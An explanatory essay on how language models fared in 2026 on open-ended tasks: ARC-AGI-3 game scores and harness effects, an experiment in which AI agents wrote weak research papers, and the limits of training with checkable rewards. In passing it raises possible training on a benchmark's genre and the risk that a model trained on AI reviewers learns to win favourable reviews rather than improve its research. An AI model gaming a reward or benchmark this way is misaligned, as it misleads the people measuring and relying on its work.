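On an open-ended task, whoever does the work must figure out part of the goal, the method or the test of success. A judge gets a case that two sides have already framed, but a scientist has to decide which idea to pursue, how long to stick with it and when the evidence is good enough. In 2026 language models seemed stuck on two such tasks, an unfamiliar video game and a research project, though they got past the video game within about six months.

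### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a successor to François Chollet's ARC puzzles. It consists of 135 simple games invented for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and guess the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

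*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve any given game. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline is h actions and a model takes a actions, the model scores

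(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release, 0.50%. Under the scoring formula, a model can make a lot of progress and still score near zero. A model that completed every level of every game, but took five times as many actions as the baseline, would score only 4%. If it completed just the first of five levels at that pace, it would score about 0.3%. The early models may have been learning more than their scores showed, as some models did on arithmetic when researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers.

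The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness. A model could get that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

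### A different harness

Astra also scored 99.9%, but on a different harness. The two results can't be compared directly, because the harness affects what a model can remember.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the problem to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the dropped messages with a summary raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair and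 objected only to harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The second keeps Astra's private reasoning and summarises long conversations, to show what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is therefore the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including one of TNW's own, instead used Astra's 99.9% on the second harness.

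With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning. On the standard harness, it scored higher with no extra reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because a model that doesn't reason in private writes more of its thinking into the notes it can keep.

Part of the apparent stall was therefore due to the test. But the models also improved, since the best score on the standard harness rose more than a hundredfold. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient, because an AI system might have to explore much more before it understood a game.

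### Practice or general skill?

Developers may have trained their newer models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. Each colour in those puzzles has a code number, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right numbers in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made its private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

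The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used. Astra has no comparable published result, so 62.7% could overstate its general skill at unfamiliar games.

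ARC-AGI-3 is also less open-ended than it looks. The player has to guess the goal, but the game moves to the next level when the player reaches it. A scientist who has solved the wrong problem gets no such signal and may not find out for years. ARC Prize says that the games' fixed rules and goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Six days to write a paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without such a signal. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded its work as a conference reviewer would. Since the findings weren't public, the agent couldn't have learned them in training or looked them up.

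One paper was about how language models take on different personalities and how well people can control this. The other was about designing a detector that warns when a model's input differs from its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. It could also give parts of the work to copies of itself.

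The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also impressed the original authors, whose own early ideas had been similar.

But both papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities scored 2 and the one on the detector scored 1. The agents dropped their best ideas after small experiments on handmade or artificial data, then wrote papers about what didn't work. David Africa, who graded the paper on personalities, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

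The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It argued from these failures that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that "a huge leap".

The agent reacted to weak evidence as if it were strong, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each of six ideas independently has a 20% chance of being right, so the chance that at least one is right is 74%. Each idea is tested in a small experiment that detects a good idea only 30% of the time and never gives a false positive. If all six experiments fail, each idea still has about a 15% chance of being right (0.14/0.94), and the chance that at least one is right falls only to 62%. If the experiments could detect a good idea 90% of the time, six failures would reduce that chance to 14%.

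### Criticism that changed little

The agents received plenty of criticism. Each could send its draft to a copy of itself acting as a reviewer and to outside AI reviewing tools. The copies never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats or claiming less. Neither started again, though both had the means to do so and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

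Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness. This agent did better at finding a real dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all of it in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

All the drafts in the experiment were bad, so it doesn't show that language models can recognise bad research but can't produce good research. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts, just as Doctor A gave every patient the same probability. To find out whether the AI reviewers can tell good work from bad, researchers would have to show them good papers too.

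There are also reasons to be cautious about the result. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the paper's question in a different way. Kapoor and his teammate Arvind Narayanan wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and the researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They published the reviews and records so that others could check their interpretation. Their own colleagues disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to let go of an idea.

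The experiment had no human control group either. The original papers took months, and an expert given six days might also have written a bad one. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would probably not have helped, because the agents didn't use the time they had. The agents' instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

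Another limitation is the choice of models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5% and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so both were weaker than later models at exploring unfamiliar games. The researchers plan to test newer models. Opus 4.8 had written even worse papers in trial runs with its reasoning switched off, so changes to the system do affect performance on this task.

### Reports from inside the companies

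AI companies have much more data on how agents do research, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

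It is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. An intern with a well-defined task doesn't have to decide whether the project is worth doing, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required a person to step in at least once.

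The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical about rapid AI self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026 as showing a roughly flat time horizon at 80% success, the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five. His later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or well-known forecasts would predict. He thinks METR's tasks make AI look better than it would on real work, because a program has to be able to mark them, which favours tidy problems over messy ones.

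OpenAI describes the same period more favourably, saying that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose agents completed 80% of half-hour tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks in January, then 81% and 60% in July. The 80% horizon would have hardly moved, even though agents completed 50% more four-hour tasks.

OpenAI also reports that its researchers give agents increasingly complex work. If they hand over harder tasks as soon as the agents can manage the easier ones, the success rate may stay the same while ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks. In OpenAI's figures, an AI system also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and the chart leaves out the uncertain cases. A flat line on the chart is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, and a rising line would be imperfect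 evidence of progress.

Anthropic has published higher estimates of how much AI helps. Its *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. METR examined the company's progress and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR's report depends on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. Neither figure shows whether the researchers or the AI chose the ideas, because a researcher with good judgement could become four times as productive with an assistant that had none.

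### What a program can check

A common explanation for this pattern is that AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation says that developers can automate a subject if the model already contains enough knowledge about it and receives exact feedback on whether its answers are correct.

In broad terms, a model attempts a problem many times during training, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever led to the successful attempts. For a maths problem this takes seconds, and developers can repeat it with a huge number of problems.

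Research has no such marker. The closest is peer review, which is slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A model trained on such verdicts would often be rewarded for a bad paper or penalised for a good one.

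The successes fit this explanation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The conjecture had already been stated precisely, and a proof can be checked step by step. AI agents have also done well in AI research where results can be scored. In an Anthropic experiment, a group of agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison. But a program could calculate how well the trained model performed, so the agents did not have to decide what would count as an advance.

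This evidence doesn't prove that the checker causes the difference. Problems with checkable answers also tend to be shorter and more clearly stated, and they have many worked examples online. Researchers can also demonstrate success on them more easily, because they can report the percentage of correct answers, which they can't do for an essay on strategy.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the distinction matters less than it seems. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, he describes how AI went from adding numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects AI research to go the same way because, like mathematics, it contains many undiscovered results that a persistent machine could find. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked persistence. They also had to decide which experiments were worth the money, and a small experiment is much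 less conclusive than a proof.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even where a checker exists, training may only help a model do what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after training with checkable rewards, using a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

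pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, a model gets the first right 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers its rate on the second to zero.

| Attempts per question | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

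With one attempt, the trained model does much better than the original. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both questions at least once, while the trained model never solves the second.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. The researchers concluded that the training they tested made models more reliable but did not give them fundamentally new ways to reason. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning could extend what it was able to solve.

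The way the training works makes this plausible. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives it 16 attempts, there is only a 1.6% chance that any will succeed, so there is usually nothing to reward. If it succeeds half the time, it gets plenty of useful feedback.

Later work disputed the conclusion. One objection is that a model may get the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. If it has a 1% chance of guessing a number correctly, 256 attempts will include a correct guess 92% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that trained models kept an advantage over the originals. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The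 trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, regardless of the number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of what one kind of training achieved in 2025 than of a permanent limit.

Their distinction between ability and reliability also depends on having a checker. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model 256 times and keep the one proof that works, so a rare success is valuable. A scientist who receives 256 research plans has to judge which one is good. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment began with reasonable ideas and then discarded them, so generating more ideas would not have solved their main problem.

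### Training without an answer key

Developers are trying to extend this kind of training to tasks without a single right answer. One method gives a second model a list of things a good answer should contain and uses that model's scores as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this method to medicine and science and found that it worked better than having the second model give one overall rating. A list can require a doctor's answer to mention a dangerous side effect, but it is harder to write one that rewards a scientist for seeing that everyone has asked the wrong question.

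Another possibility is to use AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of research could lead to rapid progress, because developers could train models on its judgments. However, a model trained this way might learn to get favorable reviews instead of doing better research. In their experiment, one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others judged unfavorably, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

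Checking may also fail because the checker makes the same mistakes. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post, gives the example of a system that makes a mistake 10% of the time. If a second pass catches 90% of those mistakes, the error rate falls to 1%. But the post adds that checking is sometimes much harder, and the calculation fails if the second pass tends to miss the same things as the first. For example, a second copy of a model will not correct the first if both accept a small experiment as sufficient.

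The flight experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests a different approach. Their models learned more from a program's best guesses, given the evidence so far, than from the right answers. Developers could similarly train a research agent on the decisions that good scientists made at each stage of a project, including decisions to abandon it. Published papers rarely record these decisions, but companies whose researchers work with agents all day could collect them. Each time a researcher redirects an agent, the correction is an example of judgement that the agent lacked.

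### A limit or a lag

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. "Current Limitations of LLMs" treats such gaps mainly as delays. It notes that GPT-4 completed 29% of METR's four-minute tasks, while Claude Mythos completes 99%, and predicts that tasks models now complete about half the time will become routine too. A commenter replies that once a benchmark becomes famous, developers work on it directly, so it stops being a guide to general ability. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both views, because models overcame the apparent barrier very quickly, but possibly with practice on similar games.

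The gap between tidy and messy tasks could grow even if AI faced no ceiling on messy ones. Suppose the length of tidy tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the length of messy tasks doubles every year. After two years, the first would have grown 64-fold and the second fourfold. AI would be further behind on messy tasks relative to tidy ones, but still improving at both.

Repeating the NeurIPS experiment with each new generation of models, on fresh questions, would give better evidence. Experts who had not worked on the questions would get the same six days and budget, and graders would judge all the papers without knowing who wrote them. Some questions should have no good answer, so that researchers could see whether an agent gives up on those and perseveres with the others. Researchers would also need to vary the memory and harness, because these mattered so much in the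 games.

A lasting limit of this kind of system would become more likely if agents kept making the same mistakes through several generations, even as their engineering improved and developers tried training them on examples of good research decisions. The evidence would be stronger if the experts succeeded where the agents failed. If the experts did no better in six days, the task would more likely be the cause of the agents' failures.
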